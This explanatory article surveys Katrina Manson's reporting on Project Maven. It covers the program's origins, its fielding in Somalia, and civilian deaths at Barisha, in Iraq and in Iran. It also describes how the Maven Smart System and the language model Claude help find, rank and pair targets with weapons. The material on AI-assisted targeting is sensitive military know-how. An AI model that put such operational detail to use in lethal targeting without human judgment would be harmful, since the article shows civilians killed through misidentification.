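# Katrina Manson's reporting on Project Maven and the rise of AI warfare

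## Katrina Manson, the book and the program it describes

Katrina Manson is a Bloomberg News reporter who covers cybersecurity, emerging technology and national security. Her book *Project Maven*, which W. W. Norton published in March 2026, is a history of the Pentagon program that brought artificial intelligence into the choosing of targets. Project Maven began in April 2017 with a narrow public task, using AI to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a software platform, mostly the work of the data company Palantir, that gathers many data feeds on one digital map and helps turn them into targets. By Manson's account every US combatant command now has it. (A combatant command is a military headquarters responsible for a region or a function. Central Command, for example, runs operations in the Middle East.)

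Manson reported from Africa for a dozen years, first for Reuters in DR Congo, Tanzania, Sierra Leone and Burkina Faso and then for the Financial Times from Kenya, where she covered 13 territories, according to *Katrina Manson*, her author page at Bradt Guides, which publishes her guidebooks. In 2017, the year Maven started, she became the Financial Times's US foreign policy and defense correspondent, and she later moved to Bloomberg. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from the book, Manson writes that in Africa she got used to measuring the gap between policy and reality, and that she wanted to do the same for AI in war.

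### Drone video and the fear of China

In the mid-2010s the American military was recording more drone video than its analysts could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson cited a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed much of what appeared on it.

The larger worry behind the video problem was China. US forces had spent fifteen years fighting lightly armed enemies in Afghanistan and Iraq, and planners now had to think about an opponent that could attack satellites and contest the air. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted automation fast enough to get ahead of such an opponent's thinking. Manson is a little skeptical of this reasoning. She told Bateman that the prospect of Chinese military AI appears in American documents before it appears in China's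 own military documents, and she suspects that people in Washington partly talked up the fear to clear the way for an American program.

They settled on computer vision, AI that finds and labels objects in images and video. One presentation the team used illustrated this with a James Bond film. As Bond rides a motorbike through a market, the labels "motorbike," "vehicle" and "basket" appear over objects in view.

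Work liked the proposal and asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel behind the idea, went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book for the national security site Lawfare. The model put a white dot on the screen each time a particular kind of object appeared. This impressed Work, who formally approved the project in April 2017.

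A dot on a screen is the first link in what the military calls the kill chain, the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and checking the result. In one Army exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, some years into the project, an AI program located and identified a tank, according to an account on the news site OODA Loop. People confirmed the detection, the system sent a rocket launcher the instruction to fire, and the rocket destroyed the tank. It was the first time American soldiers had struck a target found by an AI program.

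Manson's main finding about Maven's origins is that Cukor and his backers intended it for targeting from the start, although officials insisted in 2017 that it had nothing to do with targeting. Cukor wanted an operator to be able to click on the white dot, take its coordinates and aim at them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026) for Tech Policy Press, Manson said Work had told her that AI had always been a route to autonomy, which he divided into two kinds. "Autonomy at rest" meant software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move" meant machines crossing the front line ahead of people, in the air, on the water and under it. Both men were speaking after AI targeting had become something to take credit for, so they may have exaggerated their foresight. But their accounts also contradict the Pentagon's public position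 in 2017, which gives them some credibility.

### The colonel

Cukor, an intelligence officer, ran Maven day to day from 2017 until late 2021, under a more public director, General Jack Shanahan. His frustration with the military's tools began in the first months of the war in Afghanistan, when US forces moved to seize Kandahar airport. Cukor and a young Marine brought a computer server so large that it took up a seat on the helicopter. They kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. Cukor found all of it useless, although he told Manson that the server kept him warm after the fighting blew in the windows of the room where he worked.

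Ten years later he helped bring Palantir's data platform to Afghanistan, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks. According to Kraus, the platform combined records from different sources and revealed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. The units involved had no usable record of what other units had already done, the kind of failure that infuriated Cukor.

He drew an organizational lesson from it as well as a technical one. Armed forces usually separate the intelligence staff, who find things out, from the operations staff, who act. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. The result was the Maven Smart System, a display of intelligence that operators use themselves.

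Cukor told Manson that humans in war are "materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired." He also wanted to reduce the mistakes by which US forces killed civilians, allies and their own troops. Reviewers disagree about how much this aim shaped the work. Pollard, a former intelligence officer, reviewed the book for The Cipher Brief in *Guns Don’t Kill People…And Neither Do Robots (Yet)*, and thinks Cukor and his colleagues wanted fewer losses among both American fighters and civilians. The reviewer for the Australian magazine Inside Story thought the team cared mainly about soldiers' lives and gave little attention to civilian casualties. These readings are compatible if the first describes what the team said it wanted and the second describes where its effort went.

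Working for Cukor was hard. People in the office spoke of getting "Cukor-ed", which meant ending up working at his pace on his instruction. He told the team not to break the law but minded less about breaking policy. One early Mavenite (Manson's word for the people on the project) called him "a psychopath ... in the best way." The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), notes that the Marine Corps reprimanded him for overseeing a toxic culture.

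Cukor's most disputed decision was to send barely tested software into live wars, beginning in Somalia at the end of 2017. He argued that AI would improve only through use on the battlefield, and that a new generation of fighters would learn when to trust it only by working with it before it was ready.

This argument has some merit. Computer vision depends heavily on the scenery. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, because the background behind people was dense jungle instead of dry, dusty earth. No test range in the United States can stand in for every place the military might fight. But the same figures also weaken Cukor's case. If success in one country is such a poor guide to the next, then every new war begins with an unready system, and the people in that country live with its errors while it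 learns. The harm depends on how the software is used, since a false label only wastes an analyst's attention if the analyst is also watching the video, but can kill if someone acts on it.

Manson told Hendrix that operators need to know how a tool fails before they depend on it, and that too often they find out in combat. Her example, which doesn't involve AI, is from Afghanistan in 2001. American troops were calling in a strike with a device when its battery ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans holding the device.

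Cukor, who had insisted on fielding the software before anyone knew its flaws, later partly came around to this view. When he and Manson met again, he spoke of "dark parts" to the technology and said its users should make sure they know its flaws. He argued that wealth, stability and geographic isolation had helped America build such technology but did not excuse the country from taking care. "We have all this tech; are we the best custodians of it?" he asked.

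### Reporting on a secret program

Reporters cannot get information about Maven through the usual channels. The Pentagon keeps Maven's budget secret. The program has also been exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, since soon after the 2018 protests at Google that led the company to leave the project.

Manson came to the story through a visit in about 2023 to the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army formation that had tested Maven for targeting since 2020. The corps gave her an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System, which she wrote about in a magazine article. People who knew the program then kept telling her that she could not tell its story without Cukor. She took almost a year to persuade him. They first met in mid-2024 at the New York offices of J.P. Morgan, where Cukor, by then retired from the Marines, leads the bank's work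 on AI. He let her take almost no notes at that meeting. After that they talked every Friday for a year.

The book is based on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents, according to its publisher's page (W. W. Norton, *Project Maven*, 2026). Pollard adds that Manson drew on internal documents, emails and notes. These included a 2017 draft in which Cukor wrote that government should help venture capitalists make money from their AI investments. Manson also spoke at length with Cukor's wife, Kirsten.

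Manson wanted to establish what the algorithms had actually done for the people using them. Supporters of military AI said it would save lives and opponents said it would spread destruction, but neither side had much evidence because the military had never made the details public. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson said the usual assurance that a human will always make the decision is not sufficient. The public would need to know where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not, when commanders have decided against relying on it, and how much time a person has to second-guess the machine.

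In 1999 Manson read a book by the Polish banker Jan Bloch, published in English a century earlier as *Is War Now Impossible?* Bloch examined how mass-produced rifles and other new weapons would change war. Many people hoped that deadlier weapons would make wars short, or so gruesome that nobody would start one. Bloch expected long wars in which armies fought each other to a standstill without quick or decisive victories, which came close to describing the trenches of 1914 to 1918. But the great powers went to war anyway, despite the hope in the book's title that war had become impossible. In her work on AI warfare, Manson asks whether the prospect of AI on both sides could make a great war impossible this time, or whether that hope will fail again.

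She seems to lean toward Bloch's pessimism about quick victories. In April 2026 she pointed out to Hendrix that the United States had struck a huge number of targets in Iran and had still not achieved its goals there. But one war a few weeks old cannot settle the matter, and nobody can say how the same campaign would have gone without AI.

Kirsten Cukor's worry was more personal. She half-joked to her husband that she might end up like the widow of the Winchester rifle family, who according to folklore kept adding rooms to her house because the spirits of the rifle's victims haunted her. Manson named the book's second-to-last chapter after that house.

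### Reception

Reviewers mostly admired the book. The Economist called it "one of the most important books on war and technology in many years." Its publisher, W. W. Norton, quotes Fred Kaplan in the New York Times calling it "deeply researched and breezily written," though publishers select favorable phrases. In The Spectator, the historian Jonathan Boff found it lively and at times terrifying. Perhaps the most useful praise came from the military historian Saul David, who admitted in *Command & Deploy*, in the Literary Review, that he and other analysts had credited American rocket launchers for Ukraine's gains in the summer of 2022 without realizing that Maven was helping to find the targets.

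The book was also shortlisted for the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award, which Manson's former employer runs. In October, the judges chose *Project Maven* as one of six finalists (Roush, 2026, *FT announces shortlist for Business Book of the Year*) from an August longlist of fifteen (Roush, 2026, *Three previous winners make FT Business Book shortlist*). The prize went on December 2 to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a study of Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind, and each of the five runners-up received £10,000 (Talking Biz News, *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year*).

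Pollard praises the book highly but has two complaints. He thinks it risks overstating how new any of this is, since soldiers have always used technology to get better at killing. Yet he concedes much of the book's case for novelty when he says that a person who approves machine-made targets at industrial speed may be exercising judgment only in form. His second complaint, that the story leans on a familiar contrast between visionaries in the field and dullards at headquarters, is harder to dismiss. The book's central witness is the maverick, whom Manson interviewed weekly for a year, so its account of the bureaucracy will tend to reflect his view.

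Kraus raises the more serious worry that Manson may at times have received a curated view, because people who lead military projects usually try to control what outsiders learn about them. He still finds the book even-handed, because her tone stays neutral and she sets out conflicting accounts and leaves readers to judge between them. This is a good answer to a charge of bias but a weaker one to the worry about curation, since a reporter can treat every source fairly and still depend on what the sources chose to reveal.

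Some of the material reflects badly on the team, which is better reassurance that nobody curated it to protect the project's image. One job applicant, asked why he or she wanted to work on Maven, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." The early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant a job. The stories of Maven's successes deserve more caution, because the insiders had every reason to describe them generously and the records that could correct their accounts remain closed.

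## Somalia and Syria, 2017 to 2019: Maven's first use in combat

Robert Work wanted Maven's software used in real operations by the end of 2017. The team met the deadline that December at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. By then, the United States had spent more than a decade fighting insurgents there, chiefly the Islamist group al-Shabaab, with covert raids and drone strikes.

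Convenience was a big reason the team chose Somalia. The armed services were resisting the project, so the team turned to people it already knew, and one member knew a commander there. Failure would also attract less notice. Manson told Hendrix that if the trial went wrong in Somalia, "it wouldn't ruffle so many feathers." Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven's software, told Manson the country was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan. Shabibi (2026) repeats the remark in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military strikes.

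A drone pilot and strike analyst who served there also had this impression. He told The Intercept, an American investigative news site, that the attitude was "We can do whatever we want" and that there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes." He was not talking about Maven, but his account bears on Cukor's case for sending out unfinished software. Cukor argued that soldiers would learn the software's flaws by using it, which depends on them checking its output. If the analyst is right, the team started in a place where people did little checking.

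### From the closet to the bushes

The team struggled to get the algorithms to run at all because the military had not yet moved to cloud computing. They had to be fitted onto older systems behind layers of cybersecurity checks, and the team cut corners where it could. The models had trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia itself, but according to *Point, click, destroy*, they still made strange mistakes, such as labeling clouds as flying school buses.

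Even the correct labels were hard to use. The software looked for objects in each frame of video separately, so it might find a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, which made the truck's label flicker on and off. It also labeled everything it recognized, whether or not anyone cared about it. The analysts watching the same screen found this distracting and soon disconnected the software.

Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' job. This person worked alongside them, in effect as free labor, and persuaded them to try the algorithms again and help adjust them. One question was whether to mark a detected person with a box or a blob. A blob could cover whatever the person had on his shoulder, which might be a weapon or something harmless, while a box left it visible. Analysts needed to see it because what a man is carrying is one of the few clues to whether he is a fighter.

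Maven's breakthrough came during a live raid, when an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Such a warning could save the lives of soldiers on the ground. Manson told Hendrix that even the person responsible for persuading troops to use Maven had thought it would never work.

Yet Kraus notes that Maven's detections were still wrong more than half the time. Both can be true because a model that reports things very readily will miss less of what is there but also report more that isn't. That may be a reasonable trade-off for soldiers about to walk past a bush.

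Manson reports in her book that the first generation of models was less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's findings. The project still expanded, reaching more than 60 sites in 2018. At least eight were in Afghanistan, where the software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. Manson describes Maven's performance in the years after the Somali breakthrough as "shonky."

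### The van at Barisha

On the night of October 26, 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in northwestern Syria. Baghdadi blew himself up. Manson revealed in her book that Maven played a part in the operation.

Most American surveillance that night was focused on the compound. Shabibi writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. He identifies the vehicle as a van carrying three farm laborers home from an olive press. Helicopters hit the van, and when the men ran from it, the Americans fired on them again. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and his cousin Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, died. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a father of five, lost his right hand and later part of the arm, and his left hand was badly injured.

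The US military rejected Barakat's account. The general in command said the van had "displayed hostile intent," and in a June 2020 assessment the Pentagon concluded that the men posed a threat because they had ignored warning shots. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) reported that the military called them combatants although it had found no weapons.

NPR sued for the assessment and obtained a redacted copy. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reports that the troops watched the van drive 165 meters toward them and did nothing to turn it back before an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 meters in front of it. Even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react, on an unlit road. A pilot reported explosions from the van that suggested weapons on board, but the assessment could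 not establish what they were. Its analyst recommended a top-secret annex setting out the evidence that the men were fighters. Central Command later said it had no record that anyone wrote one, and it seems that no one contacted Barakat.

Central Command told NPR in 2023 that it had no plans for a second review. NPR (2024) reported that the United States had opened one by August 2024, but according to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results.

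The link between Maven and these deaths is plausible but not certain. It comes from combining Manson's account of the raid with NPR's account of the strike, and NPR's reporting on the Pentagon assessment does not mention AI. If Shabibi has matched the two accounts correctly, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was inside. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, told NPR that he would call it a misidentification, in which soldiers wrongly believe a vehicle is hostile.

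Computer vision of this kind offers little protection against that mistake, because labeling something a "vehicle" doesn't reveal the passengers' intentions. Spotting a van early can help the people in it only if somebody uses the extra time to find out who they are. At 15 miles per hour, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 meters that the troops watched in silence.

### Whether the software saves lives

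Supporters of Maven tend to think of cases in which people failed to see something. In their best example, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team ran the same video through Maven, the software found him in less than a second. This is evidence that a detector can catch a bystander whom a tired person might miss, but it is a single clip, which the team tested because a human had been slow on it, and the analyst did see the shepherd before the launch.

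A senior member of the Maven team, who saw American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson fourteen years later that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" because it could have recognized patterns that the people involved had missed. He may be right about that case, since an army knows what its own soldiers and vehicles look like and can train software to recognize them. But he also claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human," and Maven's early record in Somalia refutes that.

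In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for an American charity (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *"Mistakes" in War*). Maven had no part in the strike. One member of its team claimed on LinkedIn that "those ten Afghan civilians would have been alive" if nobody had delayed the effort to put AI on drone video feeds, and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay.

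The delay cannot be the whole reason that the software was absent from this strike. Google's algorithms continued to support Maven in Afghanistan until 2019 despite the staff protest, and in 2021 the military was using Maven to count the crowds at Kabul's airfield. A detector might have drawn attention to people near the target, but it could not have identified a man as an aid worker. After the strike the military said it had seen a secondary explosion, much as it had at Barisha, and later admitted that this was wrong. Better object detection would not obviously have prevented that error of interpretation.

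A Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus replies that this complaint, taken literally, is easy to dispute, because AI can save lives by quickly spotting civilians and warning signs that people miss. The shepherd's case is an example. But Kraus concedes that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, since commanders who can find targets more efficiently may decide to strike more of them, including in places where civilians are at risk. Manson similarly told Bateman that if the military asks AI only for speed and scale, there will potentially be more casualties.

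A tool could make each strike safer and still increase the total number of deaths if it led to more strikes. Finding out whether this happened requires counts of strikes and deaths from before and after the military began using it.

### The count in Somalia

Shabibi attempted this for Somalia, using Airwars records. The Intercept published the results on November 18, 2026, in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The analysis compares the two years before Maven reached Baledogle with the two years after. Of the first three figures in each period column below, two come from Airwars by way of Bot Mutiny, and deaths per strike is calculated from those two.

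| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least about 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19, but that rise is less certain. Only about nine of the 64 earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, and with numbers that small a difference of this size could be due to chance.

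Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities," which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Intercept (2023) investigated one strike under the looser rules in which the Americans mistook a woman and a child for an adult man. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without Maven's software.

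The "before" period also mixes two sets of rules, because the looser ones took effect in March 2017 and covered about nine of its 24 months. Splitting the same records at March 2017 as well as at December would show how much had changed before Maven arrived.

Figures from later years suggest that the number of strikes depends more on the president than on Maven. Task & Purpose, a military news site, cites Airwars figures of 219 strikes in Somalia during Trump's first term and 51 during Joe Biden's four years, a drop of about three quarters, even though Maven was spreading through the armed forces under Biden. But The Intercept points out that one would expect a program meant to find more targets faster to increase strikes. When a White House wants more strikes, Maven may allow it to carry out more than it otherwise would.

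The records are not enough to distinguish between these explanations because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI. The Intercept concedes that determining AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible." Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson, asked about a later strike, said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had been involved.

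The counts are also uncertain. Several armed forces can carry out drone strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria like those of Airwars risk attributing other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars also keeps a narrower count, limited to strikes that the US has declared or probably carried out, and its *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths from those strikes at 91 to 167 since 2007. Shabibi's comparison covers only four years but includes at least 104 civilian deaths, so some of them may come from strikes whose origin is disputed. Official figures probably undercount civilian deaths, because looser targeting standards make it easier to record a dead civilian as a combatant.

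Shabibi finds no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This central claim is more modest than The Intercept's headline might suggest, and on these figures it is correct. Deaths per strike did not fall, although looser rules could have hidden an improvement. Palantir's spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures to support this in the published response.

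Repeating the exercise for the present campaign will be harder because US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The United States carried out at least 104 strikes in Somalia in the first eleven months of 2026, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

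## Ukraine, Iraq and Iran: AI-assisted targeting at scale

In Somalia, Maven was a set of algorithms for analyzing drone video. With the Maven Smart System, an officer can go from a detection to a strike on one screen.

### How the Maven Smart System works

Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Before Maven, analysts had to consult separate systems that did not easily exchange data, and some information came as printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimated that people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it.

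Computer vision models search the incoming images and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other off-limits places, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Bloomberg's 2024 reporting. An analyst accepts or rejects the software's label. The software then ranks the aircraft or launchers that could hit the target, and the user can compare their distance, time to strike and fuel needs. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right."

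The newest part of Maven is a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude was the LLM in Maven when the Iran war began. Manson told Mosley (2026), in *America's first AI-fueled war is unfolding right now in Iran*, that Claude speeds up the steps leading to sign-off on a target and can help plan courses of action or pair weapons with targets. It does not look for objects in images, which is done by computer vision models from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Sean Batir, who worked on Maven at the NGA, told Manson that LLMs can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. A more routine tool, which may matter as much to allies, helps officials search the rules on which intelligence they may share with whom, a notoriously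 slow process.

### Snow, tanks and "points of interest"

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to help the American headquarters in Europe set up a targeting cell. Maven had problems almost immediately. Its models had been trained on Middle Eastern footage and now had to find tanks in snow, some with their turrets blown off. The display also often lagged by eight seconds. After a long investigation, the team found that data was crossing the Atlantic as many as four times.

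The officers called Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business and demanded better algorithms. They gathered more satellite images, and models were retrained overnight on images of the long column of tanks trying to reach Kyiv. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labeled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms down to two dozen for Ukraine. The cloud computing cost $1 million a month.

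This episode best supports Cukor's view that AI has to learn in a real war, because the team did not have enough pictures of Russian armor in Ukrainian snow beforehand. But the task also suited computer vision, since a tank is large, has a distinctive shape and is a military object no matter who is inside, which was not true of the van at Barisha.

By May, the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians what it called "points of interest." Each package often included a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. Kraus explains that this euphemism was meant to avoid any suggestion that the United States was fighting Russia directly. Manson told Bateman that the officers stayed just short of the legal definition of a target to avoid getting in trouble, but got in trouble anyway. The distinction made little difference in practice. The Ukrainians sometimes sent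 a weapon at something only seconds after the Americans found it, and Manson writes that the US seemed to be "all but punching co-ordinates into the weapons systems themselves."

The corps passed along 70 points of interest on some days and 267 on its record day. According to a passage from Manson's book that David quotes, Ukraine used these with American HIMARS rocket launchers to hit ammunition dumps, fuel depots and command posts deep behind the front.

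These figures are counts of leads, and they do not show how many leads were correct or how many the Ukrainians struck. Long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still produced ten false detections per square kilometer assessed. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometers would produce about a thousand false detections for people to discard. In 2023, a senior commander who used the system gave it a C-plus.

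### The strikes of February 2024

In tests Bloomberg reported in early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Deserts dominated Maven's training data, but Airwars reports that its accuracy can fall below 30% even in desert areas like western Iraq, where weather changes the landscape abruptly. The tests Bloomberg reported predate the addition of Claude and more than two years of work on the models. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically, but it gives no newer accuracy figure.

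On February 2, 2024, American aircraft attacked seven facilities in Iraq and Syria in response to the killing of three US service members in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped find the targets. This was the strongest confirmation until then that the US military had used AI to identify enemy targets it then hit. BNN Bloomberg's copy of the Bloomberg News story, *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, names no reporter, but Manson told Mosley that the reporting was hers.

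According to the story's opening sentence, the US used AI "to identify targets." The next sentence makes a weaker claim, attributed to Moore, that the algorithms "helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 US air strikes." Moore's quoted words, that computer vision was identifying "where there might be threats," are weaker still. In 2026 Manson said the system had narrowed down "some of the 85 targets." By that account, any given strike that night may have involved no AI.

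Moore also described the software's limits. Central Command used it to find possible targets, but not to verify them or to fire weapons. In exercises in late 2023, an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of people at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon. Officials now say Maven helps with both tasks, so either the software has improved a great deal or the military has become more willing to use it.

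One of the strikes in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few meters away. His brother Anmar, a nurse, identified the remains and told Airwars that the family took two days to gather them. The Defense Department later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. In a letter dated January 29, 2025, the Air Force chief of staff offered the family condolences without describing the strike. Anmar said the family received no compensation from the US military.

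Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process," but then said the military could not tell whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer, if true, greatly weakens the first. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets, so such an assessment would find no indication of AI even if it had been used.

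Airwars presents al-Rawi as possibly the first civilian any military has admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike, and puts a question mark in its headline. The question mark is warranted because the military admitted killing him, but the evidence that AI assisted the strike comes from Moore's general statement about that night.

### Iran: what the numbers count

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Stanley later put the total at 13,000 in 38 days. Central Command said early on that it was using "a variety of AI tools" but did not name them. Manson reported that the tools included Maven and Claude.

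The command's spokesperson told Manson that the tools generated "points of interest," according to Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). The phrase, which had been used in Ukraine to distance the United States from the war, now distinguished the software's role from the decision to shoot. Senior officials have since been more open, saying that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

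An NGA official told Manson that before Maven, the US could hit fewer than 100 targets a day. Computer vision raised that to 1,000, the official said, and LLMs raised it to 5,000.

| | Targets a day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity before Maven | under 100 | NGA official |
| Capacity with computer vision | 1,000 | NGA official |
| Capacity with computer vision and LLMs | 5,000 | NGA official |
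| Struck in Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | Central Command |
| Struck in Iran, average over 38 days | about 340 | Calculated from Stanley's total |

The average is about a third of the capacity claimed for computer vision alone and 7% of the capacity claimed with LLMs. Even the first day only reached the computer vision figure. The campaign gives no evidence for 5,000, though it doesn't prove the official wrong, because a military can have capacity it does not use.

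The pace also fell. Manson recalled a count of about 6,000 targets within the first ten days, or about 600 a day, which leaves about 7,000 for the other 28 days, or 250 a day. If finding targets had been the main constraint, the pace would probably not have fallen as the operators gained practice. Aircraft, munitions and the number of targets worth hitting probably limited the campaign more.

The official's starting figure is also doubtful. Mosley described the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq, which implies that American forces hit more than 500 targets then, long before Maven. "Under 100 a day" can hardly have been the limit for a campaign with a target list prepared in advance. It may describe how many new targets the military could find and process during a war. CSIS repeats the tenfold improvement without specifying whether it applies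 to prepared targets or new ones.

None of this measures what AI contributed. Some of the targets in Iran will have been on lists drawn up beforehand, while others were moving or newly found, and Central Command has not published how many were in each group. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI." The commander said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but faster processes do not necessarily change the number of bombs dropped.

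There is better evidence that Maven saves staff. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's CSET, found that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but the difference is about a hundredfold, so a unit using Maven could need many more people in combat and still save staff.

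Faster targeting does not correct a wrong target. On the war's first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. By May, The New York Times had reported, citing US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The coordinates were reportedly more than ten years out of date, and nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. Manson pointed out that AI drawing on an old database will repeat its errors. Software could also have helped if someone had set it up to check the target list against an ordinary source such as Google Maps.

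### A permanent program

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the growth to the war, Epic Fury, but the earlier trend could account for it. Maven had just over 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claimed that the number was doubling every six months. At that rate, it would have had about 50,000 users in January and 125,000 by September even without the war.

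In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September. The department's request for the 2027 fiscal year includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. The Marine Corps expanded its licenses on October 1 and opened the system to all its commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). NATO has had a version since spring 2025, and in October 2025 Manson learned that ten member countries were seeking it for their own forces.

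Much of this use has little to do with strikes. Stanley said in September that Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people use it to choose targets.

Public information has not kept up with this growth. In November the office in charge of Maven became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's orders. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the office to tell the public more, as its predecessor had done.

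### Accept, accept, accept

Military leaders often promise that there will always be a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which Manson told Hendrix implies something closer to supervision. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is enough, so an official could satisfy the policy with much less than leaders promise.

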